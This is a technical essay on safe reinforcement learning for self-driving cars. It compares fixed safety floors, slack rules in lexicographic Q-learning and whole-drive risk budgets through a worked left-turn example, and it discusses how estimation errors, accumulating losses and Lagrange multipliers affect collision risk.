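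Requiring each action to meet the safety floor doesn't guarantee that the whole policy stays above it. Li and Czarnecki warn that the resulting policies "can be arbitrarily bad", even if another policy would stay above the floor in every state. One reason is that the risks of many acceptable decisions add up over a drive.

### A floor with inaccurate safety values

The fourth objection applies whether or not the agent clips values during training. A fixed floor compares the output of a deep Q-network with an absolute number, but Li and Czarnecki point out that the network may never converge to the true safety values. Tercan and Prabhu add that the usual convergence proof would not apply even if the agent stored its values in a table. The proof relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This equation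 no longer holds when the agent ranks its aims and sets thresholds for them.

The simplest kind of error is one that affects every action equally. If the floor is −0.05 and all the safety values at the left turn are wrong by the same amount, the agent makes these choices:

| Error in every safety value | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 too low | Brake | Brake |
| 0.02 too low | Creep | Brake |
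| None | Go | Brake |
| 0.08 too high | Go | Brake |
| 0.12 too high | Go | Creep |

When the values are 0.05 too low, the estimates in light traffic are −0.06, −0.07 and −0.09. Every action falls below the floor, so the agent chooses the one with the highest value, which is braking. It also brakes in heavy traffic, so the car never goes. When the values are 0.12 too high, creeping in heavy traffic appears to have a safety value of −0.03. Creeping then passes the floor and is faster than braking, so the agent creeps forward at a true risk of 0.15, three times the limit.

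The estimate for braking is then 0.04, an impossible value because a safety value can't be above 0. A designer could build the network so that its output never exceeds 0, but creeping would still pass at −0.03.

Testers will easily notice a car that never turns, but a car that accepts too much risk may drive well for a long time before it crashes. A designer who sees the car stuck at the intersection will probably lower the floor until it moves. If the values are 0.05 too low, a floor of −0.10 restores the correct choice in both light and heavy traffic. But wherever the network is accurate, the car will now accept a risk of 0.10. The designer is then tuning the floor by trial and error, like a penalty weight, and it has lost the advantage of meaning the same thing in every situation.

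A network's errors usually differ between actions and states, and no single floor can correct for that. Suppose that each safety value has an independent, normally distributed error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05. At the left turn, going in light traffic (true value −0.04) should pass, and creeping in heavy traffic (true value −0.15) should fail. This is how often each one passes under three different floors:

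| Floor | Going passes in light traffic | Creeping passes in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 34% | 0.5% |
| −0.05 | 58% | 2.3% |
| −0.10 | 88% | 16% |

Lowering the floor gets the car through light traffic more often, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions.

Choosing the fastest admissible action also favours actions whose safety the network has overrated. With a floor of −0.05, creeping in heavy traffic passes only if its estimated safety value is at least 0.10 too high. When it passes, the estimate is 0.12 too high on average, even though the network's errors average 0 over all states. The agent then chooses creeping because it is faster than braking. If the agent had five equally dangerous fast actions with independent errors, at least one would pass in 11% of heavy-traffic states instead of 2.3%. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in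 which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

This argument is an inference from how selection works, and it depends on the assumed errors. Training partly counteracts the effect, because an agent that is still learning will try the overrated action, sometimes collide, and lower its estimate. An underrated action gets fewer corrections because the agent seldom takes it. But once training ends, the agent stops learning from its mistakes, and any action it still overrates stays overrated.

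### Measured errors and how to reduce them

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measured errors of this kind in simulated robots. It examined two established methods that limit the total cost of an episode, where a cost is a positive number for something unsafe. Constrained policy optimization keeps each change to the policy small and the predicted cost within the limit. PID Lagrangian adjusts the weight on costs during training. Both rely on a network that estimates future costs, much like a learned safety value with the sign reversed.

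Gao and colleagues compared the network's cost estimates with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were consistently and significantly too low for both methods and in various environments, which means the networks' safety values were too optimistic. Their explanation for the violations is the same as in the argument about fast actions: unsafe actions with high rewards look safe, so the agent selects them. The comparison shows that the estimates are biased, but it doesn't separate the effect of this selection from other causes.

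Another cause is that Q-learning uses the highest estimated value among the next actions. Suppose two actions both have a true safety value of −0.05, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.02 too high or 0.02 too low. The higher estimate is −0.03 three times out of four and −0.07 otherwise, for an average of −0.04. The target is therefore 0.01 too high on average, even though the errors in each action's estimate average to zero. With nine actions, the highest estimate is almost always −0.03. These errors also spread to earlier states. When γ = 0.99, an error of 0.0001 added at each step can build up to 0.01.

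The standard remedy is double Q-learning, which uses one network to pick the best next action and another to evaluate it. If the first network overestimates an action's value, the error affects learning less, unless the second network overestimates it too. Li and Czarnecki trained their agents this way, as did Giuseppi and Pietrabissa. Gao and colleagues note that double Q-learning works less well in methods with a separate policy network. The policy changes slowly in those methods, so the two sets of estimates stay too similar to remove the bias.

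Gao and colleagues' own method stores the unsafe states that the agent has visited. When the agent reaches a state that resembles its ten nearest neighbours among these, the method adds an extra cost, which increases with the resemblance. It also raises the extra cost if the cost estimates are lower than the costs of sampled episodes, and reduces it if they are higher. This brought the average error close to zero. In simulated running tasks with a speed limit, the agent stayed within its cost limit throughout training. In navigation tasks with hazards, it exceeded the limit much less than agents trained with the older methods, and performed about as well or better.

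A simpler approach is to add the same amount to every cost estimate, which is much like raising the floor. Gao and colleagues tried this with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Performance fell, and the agent broke its limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. So extra caution everywhere doesn't reliably make an agent safer, and it matters where the caution applies.

The size of these errors for a car is hard to estimate from the robot experiments. The robots' costs add up over an episode, with a limit of 25 in most of the experiments, so errors in them don't translate into collision probabilities. Measuring a driving agent's errors in the same way would also take far more than 1,000 episodes. For a collision risk of 0.05, 1,000 drives from the same state give a standard error of about 0.007, which is small enough to detect the errors of 0.05 and 0.12 at the left turn. Reducing the standard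 error to 0.0005, the margin for a floor of −0.05 at γ = 0.99, would take about 190,000 drives. The correction also needs examples of unsafe states, which Gao and colleagues say are prohibitively expensive to collect in driving. They suggest building the memory from existing data instead.

Other methods make the estimates deliberately pessimistic. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes an agent that learns from recorded data and can't correct its estimates by trying things out. The method trains several networks to estimate cost and uses an upper confidence bound, a value toward the high end of what their estimates suggest. This raises the estimated cost most where the networks disagree, typically in situations with little data. According to the paper, this leaves the agent fewer policies to choose from. The bound also does little to offset errors that all the networks share.

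Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, study methods that learn from stored experience, as deep Q-learning does. They attribute violations partly to biased cost estimates and partly to exploration that ignores cost. Their agent learns a distribution of future costs instead of a single average. This helps with collisions because an average risk of 0.05 could mean many small dangers or one rare disaster. The method leaves out part of the estimated distribution to make learning more stable. In tests that included autonomous driving, they report that cost was controlled during training and safety was "competitive" afterward, which is a weaker claim than having removed the bias.

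Learned estimates can also be too cautious. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the probability that an agent will reach its goal without entering an unsafe region. A fixed discount factor makes the estimate lower than the true probability, and a compensation factor makes it significantly less conservative. Some of the paper's comparison methods kept their costs low by staying in safe areas and never finishing the task.

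A fixed floor leaves the designer little room to make the safety values pessimistic. At the left turn in light traffic, going falls below the floor once the values are more than 0.01 too low, and the car stops moving once they are more than 0.03 too low. Lowering the values by 0.05 to correct for an optimistic network would therefore leave the car stuck here if they were already accurate. But an error that affects every action equally doesn't change the differences between their values, which is why Li and Czarnecki measure each action against the best one available.

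## Measuring acceptable loss from the safest available action

Under a slack rule, the agent compares each action with the safest one available and accepts a small loss in safety. Li and Czarnecki adapted the rule from route planning, where the planner knows the roads and travel times in advance. A learning agent has only estimates, so it matters which errors affect the comparison.

### Slack in route planning

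In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) planned routes for a car that can drive itself on main roads and highways but needs a human driver elsewhere. The planner aims to keep the trip short and to spare a tired driver from driving. They considered a strict lexicographic order too rigid because it forbids trades such as accepting a minimal risk for a large cost saving, so they allowed some slack. When the driver is alert, travel time comes first, but the planner may add up to 10 seconds to the expected trip if this lets the car drive itself for more of the way. When the driver is tired, avoiding fatigue comes first.

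Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, extends value iteration, a standard planning method. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values converge. It resembles Q-learning but uses known transition probabilities instead of trial and error. The lexicographic version first computes the values for travel time. In every state, it then removes the actions that are worse than the best one by more than the slack, and computes the values for fatigue using only the remaining actions.

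The 10 seconds apply to the whole trip, but the planner removes actions one intersection at a time. To keep the total loss within a limit δ, Wray and colleagues set the slack for each decision to

η = (1 − γ)δ

With γ = 0.99, a limit of 10 seconds leaves only 0.1 seconds per decision. This is described as a worst-case guarantee that designers can relax in practice.

They tested the planner on street maps of ten cities. North of Boston Common, it chose a fairly direct route for an alert driver and, for a tired driver, a longer one on which the car could drive itself. But the slack in these tests applied to travel time, which is much easier to predict than the risk of a collision. Wray and Zilberstein's *Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* extended the method to planners that can't observe the whole state.

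### Slack with learned safety values

Li and Czarnecki describe their own method as essentially the Q-learning version of lexicographic value iteration. An action is admissible if

Q(s, a) ≥ max Q(s, a′) − slack

where the max is over the actions that the higher aims have left open. The agent selects an action as follows:

1. Start with all nine actions.
2. For the highest-ranked aim, find the best action and keep every action within the slack of it.
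3. Repeat this for each lower aim, using only the actions that remain.
4. After the last aim, choose at random from what is left.

At the left turn in light traffic, all three actions pass the safety step with a slack of 0.05. Suppose the traffic-rule values are −0.02 for braking, −0.40 for creeping onto the crosswalk and −0.01 for going. With a slack of 0.2 for this aim, the agent drops creeping. The last aim is speed, so the agent goes.

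During training, the agent sometimes explores one of the aims. It then ignores the lower aims and picks a random action from those the higher aims allow. When it explores traffic rules, it still avoids actions that look dangerous. When it explores safety, it may try any valid action, including going in heavy traffic, because it has to learn how dangerous that is.

The ranking also affects learning, because the agent considers only the next actions that pass the safety step when it updates its traffic-rule values. Otherwise it might value a state for a lawful move that is too dangerous to make. Once the safety values have converged, learning the traffic rules is ordinary Q-learning with fewer actions.

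Li and Czarnecki used a slack of 0.2 for safety during training, then tuned it by hand on the training scenarios before testing.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

If the network adds the same error to every action's safety value, the error appears on both sides of the slack formula and cancels. At the left turn, an agent with a slack of 0.05 goes in light traffic and brakes in heavy traffic, whether all the values are 0.05 too low or 0.12 too high. With a fixed floor of −0.05, the low values kept the car waiting and the high values made it creep into heavy traffic. The error still cancels if it differs between states, as long as it is the same for every action within a state.

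Slack gives no such protection when the network misjudges a single action. Suppose it estimates going in heavy traffic at −0.10 instead of the true −0.60. Braking is still the best action at −0.08, which puts the threshold at −0.13. Going passes this threshold and is faster than braking, so the agent goes, at a true risk of 0.60. With a floor of −0.05, an estimate of −0.10 would have failed, and the agent would have braked.

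The floor isn't much safer than the slack rule against an error this large. The agent would go once the network overrated going by 0.47 with the slack rule, or by 0.55 with the floor. The difference matters more for creeping, where an error of 0.02 is enough with the slack rule, compared with 0.10 with the floor.

A network's errors are probably partly shared between actions and partly specific to each one. The table shows results at the left turn for the two extreme cases, one where all actions in a state have the same error and one where each action has an independent error. As in the earlier example with a fixed floor, the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

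| Errors | Rule | Goes in light traffic | Creeps in heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Floor of −0.05 | 58% | 2% |
| Shared | Slack of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |
| Independent | Floor of −0.05 | 59% | 17% |
| Independent | Slack of 0.05 | 48% | 39% |

The slack rule is perfect when errors are shared, but it does worse than the floor in both kinds of traffic when they are independent. One reason is that the slack rule compares two estimates, each with its own error, while the floor rule compares one estimate with a fixed number. Another is that creeping in heavy traffic is only 0.02 outside the slack. The 17% for the floor includes cases where no action reaches the floor and creeping has the highest estimate.

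The case for slack therefore depends on how much of the estimation error is shared across actions. The shared part is probably large, since all the estimates come from one network, but Li and Czarnecki don't measure it.

Errors of scale also cause problems for slack. If the network halves every safety value, the difference between braking and creeping in heavy traffic shrinks from 0.07 to 0.035. Creeping then falls within a slack of 0.05, so the agent creeps at a true risk of 0.15. An agent with a floor of −0.05 would still brake, because it would estimate braking at −0.04 and creeping at −0.075. Lowering the discount factor γ has a similar effect on collisions further in the future, so a designer who changes γ has to choose the slack again.

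### When every action is dangerous

Even with the true safety values, the agent's behaviour depends heavily on the slack:

| Slack | Light traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Brake | Brake |
| 0.01 to just under 0.03 | Creep | Brake |
| 0.03 to just under 0.07 | Go | Brake |
| 0.07 to just under 0.52 | Go | Creep |
| 0.52 or more | Go | Go |

Only a slack between 0.03 and 0.07 gives the sensible result in both kinds of traffic. A fixed floor would work over a wider range, from −0.04 down to just above −0.15. With a slack of 0.2, which Li and Czarnecki used in training, the agent creeps in heavy traffic, even though braking already has a risk of 0.08 there and creeping nearly doubles it to 0.15. The agent allows the same extra risk whether the safest action is almost harmless or already dangerous.

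Measuring acceptable loss from the safest available action can be a serious mistake in an emergency. Suppose another driver runs a red light, and the safety values are −0.50 for braking, −0.52 for creeping and −0.54 for going. With a slack of 0.05, all three actions are acceptable, so the agent chooses the fastest and adds four percentage points to a risk that is already 50%. With a fixed floor, no action would pass, and the agent would brake because that is the safest option.

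The slack rule also cannot show that every action is too dangerous, because the best action always passes. A designer could add a warning for when the best safety value falls below some level, but the warning would depend on the absolute accuracy of the network, which slack was supposed to avoid.

Some researchers see an advantage in always having an allowed action. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein study planning problems in which an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. They prove that under standard conditions, adding ranked aims with slack never makes such a problem unsolvable, whereas adding fixed limits that are too tight can. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) recommend ranked aims when a designer wants the safest possible policy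 but doesn't know how safe it can be.

This argument is good for a car already in the middle of an intersection, since it has to do something. It is less convincing for a parked car, which may be right not to set off if the route is dangerous. It is no reason to prefer slack to the floor in Gábor and colleagues' method, which also falls back on the safest action.

### How small losses add up

Each decision can reduce safety by at most the slack, but these losses can add up over the many decisions in a drive because an action's safety value does not include losses the agent accepts later.

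To find the largest possible total, let V*(s) be the best safety value the agent could achieve from state s, and V(s) the value under the policy it actually follows. Q*(s, a) is the true safety value of action a. If the agent takes action a, its total loss is

V*(s) − V(s) = [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ] + γ × the average of [ V*(s′) − V(s′) ]

The first bracket is the loss from the current decision, which is at most the slack. If D is the largest total loss from any state, the second term is at most γD. So D ≤ slack + γD, which rearranges to

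D ≤ slack / (1 − γ)

Li and Czarnecki give the same guarantee for their agent. With a slack of 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the total loss is at most 20. If safety values lie between −1 and 0, this bound excludes no policy, because none could lose more than 1. Their full reward also penalizes near misses, which can happen at many steps in the same drive, so its values could fall as low as −100 at γ = 0.99. The guarantee would then rule out losses above 20, but it would still permit a loss of a fifth of the whole range.

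Large losses are possible in practice as well as in the formula. Suppose that at every step the agent can choose between a perfectly safe action and a faster one with a 5% chance of an immediate collision. The faster action has a safety value of −0.05, so a slack of 0.05 allows it at every step. The agent chooses it each time and has a 90% chance of crashing within 45 steps, or 4.5 seconds if each step lasts 0.1 seconds.

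In ordinary driving, the agent seldom faces such a choice for long. On an empty road, all the reasonable actions are about equally safe, so the agent uses hardly any of its slack. An agent with a slack of 0.2 may therefore drive quite well, but we can't expect this on the basis of the guarantee.

Guaranteeing a total loss of at most 0.05 requires a slack of 0.0005 when γ = 0.99. This is far too small for the left turn, where even creeping in light traffic is 0.01 worse than braking, so the car would always brake and never turn. Lowering γ to 0.9 would allow a slack of 0.005, which is still too small. The lower γ would also limit the agent to looking about one second ahead, so the guarantee would improve mainly because it ignored later collisions.

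Learning errors weaken the guarantee further. If each estimate may be wrong by up to e, an action that passes can be worse than the best one by the slack plus 2e, because the estimate may be too high for the chosen action and too low for the best one. The limit on the total loss becomes (slack + 2e)/(1 − γ). With e = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 10 even with no slack.

### Slack small enough for a proof

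Skalse and colleagues use slack for a narrower purpose. Their slack is tiny and only lets the agent treat equally safe actions as tied when its estimates of their safety differ slightly.

They prove that an agent with a table of values converges to the best policy under a strict ranking. The proof requires the usual conditions for Q-learning and a positive slack smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions in a state. Taken literally, this condition cannot be met when two actions tie exactly, because the smallest gap is then zero, yet ties are where a lower-ranked aim matters. The condition presumably refers to the smallest gap between actions whose values differ.

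The smallest gap at the left turn is 0.01, between braking and creeping in light traffic. The slack would have to be smaller than that, so the agent would learn to brake in every state. The proof covers strict rankings, but not an agent that accepts a real loss in safety to save time. Skalse and colleagues call the condition "quite strong" and note that designers generally can't know the smallest gap in advance.

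For larger slacks, the proof limits the loss only to slack/(1 − γ) for each of the two highest aims. An example in which the agent gives up the same small reward at every step shows that no smaller limit would hold for every problem. The limit doesn't extend to a third aim, because a slightly different choice on the first two can lead to arbitrary results on the third.

The experiments compared agents with ranked aims to three existing methods that limit cost or the chance of a high cost. The agents with ranked aims tried to minimize cost first and maximize reward second. The slack was a small percentage of the best action's value.

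In a version of the cart-and-pole problem, the agents had to keep the cart within a safe region. Deep Q-learning with ranked aims was among the safer agents, and of those it earned the most reward, about as much as ordinary deep Q-learning. In a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent sometimes moved in a random direction, it was the safest agent but earned no reward, much as a car could stay safe by never turning. Two policy-gradient methods with ranked aims earned the highest rewards of any agent in the grid and were about as safe as two of the existing methods.

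The third test is the most relevant to driving. A car had to cross an intersection in dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. All the methods learned to reach the destination more often than an agent acting at random, but their collision cost was about the same. Skalse and colleagues say that the agents with ranked aims "fail gracefully" because they improve on the second aim when the first is too difficult. This is a poor way for a car to fail, because it arrives more often but still collides about as much as a random driver. The existing methods did no better on collisions, so the result isn't evidence against slack in particular.

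### Slack for a whole drive

The slack allowed at each decision can also be too small. Suppose a designer accepts a total safety loss of 0.05 for a drive with one left turn. Turning in light traffic loses 0.03, which is within the total. But with γ = 0.99, the guarantee allows a loss of only 0.0005 at each decision, so the agent will not turn. It cannot carry over unused slack from the empty road to the turn.

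If the designer raises the slack to 0.03 for every decision, the car can turn, but the total is no longer guaranteed to stay within 0.05, because two such turns in quick succession could exceed that limit. Miura and colleagues report that Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein examined this problem in 2015 and found that allowing slack at each decision can produce a policy "arbitrarily worse" than the best one.

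The slack can instead apply to the expected total from the start of the run. Pineda and colleagues did this by solving a series of constrained planning problems, each with a limit on total cost. Miura and colleagues show that the best policy may then have to choose actions at random, as when mixing fast and cautious trips made the most progress within a collision limit.

Miura and colleagues compared the two kinds of slack in simulation. In a search-and-rescue task, the first aim was to reach a survivor quickly and the second was to save fuel. Changing the slack allowed at each decision made the results jump, whereas changing the slack allowed over the whole run gave a finer balance between the aims. They also simulated a car on three racetracks. On one, the planner with slack at each decision failed to give up any time for its other aims, although this made no significant difference to the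 results for those aims. On the other two, both planners had similar results, but the results fluctuated more with slack at each decision.

Skalse and colleagues saw only gradual changes when they varied the slack in the cart-and-pole problem, so the jumps aren't inevitable. They do occur in the left turn, where raising the slack from 0.069 to 0.070 makes the agent creep into heavy traffic. None of Miura and colleagues' tests ranked collision risk first. The racetrack planner penalized entering unsafe places, but this penalty ranked below both speed and smoothness.

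Their planner was also given a model of how its actions would affect the car, so it could calculate the lowest achievable cost, add the slack, and use the result as a fixed limit for the whole run. A driving agent would have to estimate the lowest achievable risk from experience, and any error in that estimate would shift the limit by the same amount.

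## Setting a risk budget for the whole drive

Limiting the risk of each decision doesn't limit the total risk of a drive. Suppose a drive includes ten left turns in light traffic, and going adds an independent collision risk of 0.04 each time. Every turn meets a floor of −0.05, but the chance of at least one collision is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 0.335.

A designer who knew the number of turns could keep the risk of the whole drive at 2% by limiting each of five equally risky turns to about 0.4%, or each of twenty to about 0.1%. But some drives have more turns than others, and some turns are riskier than others. A budget limits the total risk of the drive instead, so the agent can take more risk where it saves a lot of time and less elsewhere. To stay within the budget, the agent has to account for the risks it has already taken and the ones still to come.

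### Costs during the drive and costs at the end

An action value counts only future rewards, so a fixed floor doesn't limit the total safety penalty when penalties arise during the drive. Suppose each near miss gives a reward of −1 and the designer wants at most three per drive, so the floor is −3 with no discounting. After two near misses, an action that will lead to two more has a value of −2. That passes the floor, so the agent can take the action and end the drive with four near misses. The value estimate can't reflect the first two because the agent's state doesn't include them.

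Tercan and Prabhu report that Vamplew and co-authors found this failure in thresholded lexicographic Q-learning. The method did much better than a weighted sum on problems where most of the best trade-offs could not be reached with any weighting. It did worse when rewards arrived before the end of the episode, because it ignored what the agent had already received.

A collision that ends the drive doesn't cause this problem, because a car that is still driving has a running total of 0. Tercan and Prabhu say the safety aim of Li and Czarnecki's agent has rewards only at the end. But the agent's full safety reward also penalizes near misses, which can happen many times in a drive. By Tercan and Prabhu's definitions, the agent therefore faces the type of problem on which Vamplew and co-authors saw the method fail. Using slack instead of a floor gives the agent some protection, because past penalties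 are the same for every action now available and cancel out when it compares each action with the best one.

The failure in Tercan and Prabhu's maze, where reaching the goal ranked above avoiding bad tiles, has a different cause. They say that replacing the floor with slack also leads to contradictory requirements, but do not explain why. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, standing still for one step lowers the value for reaching the goal by at most 0.01. Starting a detour that adds two steps lowers it by up to 0.02. A slack large enough to allow the detour also lets the agent stand still at every step, so it may never arrive.

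Collision avoidance doesn't lead to this contradiction, because a car can avoid collisions without reaching its destination. The contradiction would arise if a designer ranked arrival first or defined safety as reaching the destination unharmed. An agent with only a collision penalty therefore avoids both failures, but also penalizing near misses exposes it to the failure that Vamplew and co-authors found. In either case, ten acceptable turns can still add up to a risk of 0.335.

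### Keeping track of the slack that is left

Li's master's thesis *Autonomous Driving* (2019), which builds on the work with Czarnecki, gives an example of how slack at each decision goes wrong. An agent has three actions. The first has a cost of 1 and returns the agent to the same state, the second has a cost of 10 and ends the episode, and the third has no cost and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9 and the slack is 2.

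The third action is best, with a value of 0. The first has a value of −1 because Q-learning assumes that the agent will choose the third action next. This puts the first action within the slack, while the second, with a value of −10, is outside it. But an agent that keeps choosing the first action also gets a total discounted return of −10, so the slack rule allows one policy and forbids another that is equally bad.

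Making the slack smaller prevents this, but it spreads the allowance evenly over the episode, so the agent can't save unused allowance from an empty road for a later turn.

Li proposes that the agent keep track of how much slack it has left. At each step, it considers only choices whose expected loss, compared with the safest option, is within the remaining slack. It then updates the remaining slack:

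slack left after this step = (slack left before it) / γ − expected loss at this step

Suppose the total slack is 0.05 and there is no discounting (γ = 1). The agent uses none of the slack on an empty road before it reaches the left turn. Making the turn uses 0.03 and leaves 0.02, so the agent can't make a second turn like the first. If the slack were set separately for each decision, the agent would have made either both turns or neither.

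With discounting, the remaining slack grows over time because later losses count for less. At γ = 0.99, an unused slack of 0.05 grows to 0.137 after ten seconds, which is enough for four turns. This growth is consistent with the guarantee, which covers discounted risk measured from the start of the drive. But passengers would hardly accept that a car should be allowed to take more risk because it has just spent ten seconds on an empty road.

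Li proves that the exact version of this method finds all the policies that stay within the total slack, and no others. This version requires the probabilities of what will happen next, because the agent uses them to calculate its expected loss. Suppose the agent has 0.02 of slack left and the next intersection has light traffic half the time. If it plans to go in light traffic and brake in heavy traffic, its expected loss is half of 0.03, or 0.015, which is within the remaining slack.

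A simpler version uses the loss in the state that actually occurs instead of these probabilities. If traffic is light, going loses 0.03, which is more than the 0.02 left, so the agent brakes. This version misses some acceptable policies, but Li argues that it is strictly better than allowing equal slack at every decision. The thesis reports no experiments with either version.

Both versions limit the extra risk compared with the safest possible drive. If even the safest drive has a collision risk of 0.30, a total slack of 0.05 allows a risk of 0.35. A designer who wants to limit the collision risk itself needs a different method.

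### A limit on average cost

A constrained Markov decision process has a cost as well as a reward, and a limit d on the expected total cost:

maximize the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d

If a collision costs 1, ends the drive, and is the only source of cost, the expected total cost without discounting is the probability of a collision. With d = 0.02, the agent should make as much progress as possible while colliding on no more than 2% of drives.

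The usual way to train such an agent uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is a penalty weight that adjusts itself. The agent maximizes reward − λ × cost, and after each round of training it updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + ν × (measured cost − d))

The step size ν controls how quickly λ changes. While the cost is above d, λ rises and the agent becomes more cautious. When the cost is below d, λ falls, but not below 0, because a negative value would reward collisions.

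The designer sets d, a collision risk that people can understand, and training finds the matching weight λ. But λ may never settle. In the earlier example, the fast policy makes 1 unit of progress at a risk of 2%, and the cautious one makes 0.6 units at 0.2%. With d = 1% and ν = 100, λ starts at 0 and rises by 1 in each round while the agent drives fast. Once λ passes about 22.2, the agent switches to the cautious policy, and λ falls by 0.8 per round until the agent switches back.

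Over many rounds, the agent drives fast 44% of the time, which is the best mix of the two policies within the limit. But if training stops during a fast round, the deployed car has twice the permitted risk. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving*, warn that multipliers are prone to large oscillations of this kind.

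Discounting the cost can make the budget almost meaningless for a long drive. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, a collision one minute into the drive has a discounted cost of only 0.0024. A car that crashed one minute into every drive would meet a discounted budget of 0.02. A budget for the whole drive therefore has to use undiscounted costs, which is possible as long as every drive ends.

### What the average can hide

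Even without discounting, a budget limits only the average risk across drives. Suppose the agent uses a policy with a collision risk of 0.10 for a fifth of its drives and a policy with no risk for the rest. Its average risk is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, which meets a budget of d = 0.02 exactly, even though passengers on the riskier drives face five times that limit.

Li considers only policies that don't choose at random. Li's reason is that a random mixture of policies may do better on average over many trials, but the agent follows only one of them in any single trial.

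One defence of averages is that a fleet with an average risk of 0.02 has the same expected number of collisions however it distributes the risk. There may also be good reason to distribute it unevenly, because a budget, unlike a limit on each decision, lets the agent take risks where they gain the most. Setting an equal limit on every drive loses part of that advantage. But if the riskier fifth of drives are all the drives through one neighbourhood, the people who live there bear all the risk while other passengers get most of the benefit.

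A designer who objects to this can use a state-dependent multiplier, λ(s), instead of a single λ. Each state then has its own update:

λ(s) ← max(0, λ(s) + ν × (expected cost from s − d))

Suppose the riskier fifth are the drives that start in rain. A single multiplier doesn't change, because the average cost is exactly at the limit of 0.02. A state-dependent multiplier applies the limit to rainy starts separately, and their expected cost is 0.10, which is 0.08 too high. The multiplier for rain rises until the agent drives more carefully in rain, while the multiplier for dry weather stays at 0.

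This works only if the state shows which drives are dangerous. If the agent chooses its policy at random before each drive, every drive starts in the same state with an average risk of 0.02, so λ(s) does not rise. The agent must also estimate the cost from each state separately, so errors in learned values matter more than they do for an average measured over many drives.

In some states, no action can meet the limit. At the left turn in heavy traffic, even braking has a risk of 0.08, so with d = 0.02 the multiplier keeps rising throughout training. The agent correctly brakes, but the growing penalty can make training unstable. The designer can at least tell from the constantly rising multiplier, as from a breached floor, that the limit can't be met.

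### Constraints that change with the scene

Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, object that the constraints are usually static. They compare two scenes in which the agent's car is going straight. In one, a neighbouring car poses no conflict, and in the other it intends to turn across the agent's path. They argue that existing methods tend to choose similar actions in both scenes because these methods use fixed rules to convert quantities such as speed and distance into a cost.

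They make the same complaint about methods that replace a dangerous action with the nearest safe one. These methods often take the boundary between safe and dangerous actions from recorded demonstrations and then keep it fixed, so it may be too loose in one scene and too strict in another.

Brain-SAD represents each neighbouring car by its relative distance, bearing, speed and heading. It predicts several steps of interaction with these cars and derives a danger signal, which Rong and colleagues call a fear reaction by analogy with the brain. When the signal is mild, the agent uses a long-term policy whose cost depends on the predicted effects of its action. When the signal is strong, a short-term policy restricts the car to a safe region whose boundary depends on the cars posing the danger. Rong and colleagues report that Brain-SAD succeeds more often than existing methods, completes the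 task faster and recovers from collisions faster.

Their complaint is convincing when the cost is a proxy for danger, such as the distance to the next car, because a ten-metre gap can be harmless behind a car at a steady speed and dangerous beside one that is about to turn. It is less convincing when the cost measures collisions directly. A collision should have the same cost in both scenes, and the safety value will differ between them if the state includes signs that the other car will turn. An agent that behaves the same way in both scenes may do so because its state is incomplete or its values are inaccurate.

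A changing cost also makes the budget harder to interpret. An expected total of 0.02 collisions has a clear meaning, but a total of 0.02 on a fear scale doesn't correspond to any particular collision risk. The designer would have to test the car to find out how many collisions the budget allows.

### Learning safety before performance

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a budget with agents that learn only from recorded data. In each training step, the agent first learns to reduce the expected cost, then learns to increase the reward, with a multiplier on cost in the second phase so that it doesn't undo what it learned in the first. In both phases, it must stay close to the recorded behaviour, because its estimates for actions outside that data are unreliable.

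As usual, the multiplier rises when the estimated cost is above the budget and falls when it is below. Yang and colleagues say this avoids tuning the weight by hand, which would take a long time and depend on the task. They estimate the cost from a random batch of recorded data. This may be a weakness, because the data reflect the risks taken by earlier policies, and the new policy may take different ones.

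They tested the method on 12 simulated robot tasks, five from a set called Safety Gymnasium and seven from Bullet Safety Gym. They count an agent as safe if its average cost is below the budget, and ignore how far below it is. This treatment of safety is satisficing, because an agent that uses 90% of its budget counts as no less safe than one that uses none. These are the results for LexiSafe and LSPC-O, an earlier method that trains separate models for safety and performance:

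| | LexiSafe | LSPC-O |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks within the budget | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average reward, Safety Gymnasium | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Average share of budget used, Safety Gymnasium | 65% | 15% |
| Average reward, Bullet Safety Gym | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Average share of budget used, Bullet Safety Gym | 50% | 23% |

LexiSafe earned slightly more reward than LSPC-O but used much more of its budget. This is a good trade if the designer accepts the full risk that the budget allows, but LSPC-O may be better if the designer set the budget generously to allow for errors. Each LexiSafe result is an average over 250 runs, so a cost below the budget doesn't mean every run stayed within it.

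The test closest to driving used MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with separate costs for crashes and speed. Yang and colleagues trained the agent with crashes ranked above speed and then with the order reversed. In both cases, the agent first met the limit on the higher-ranked cost, then the lower-ranked one, and then increased its reward while staying within both.

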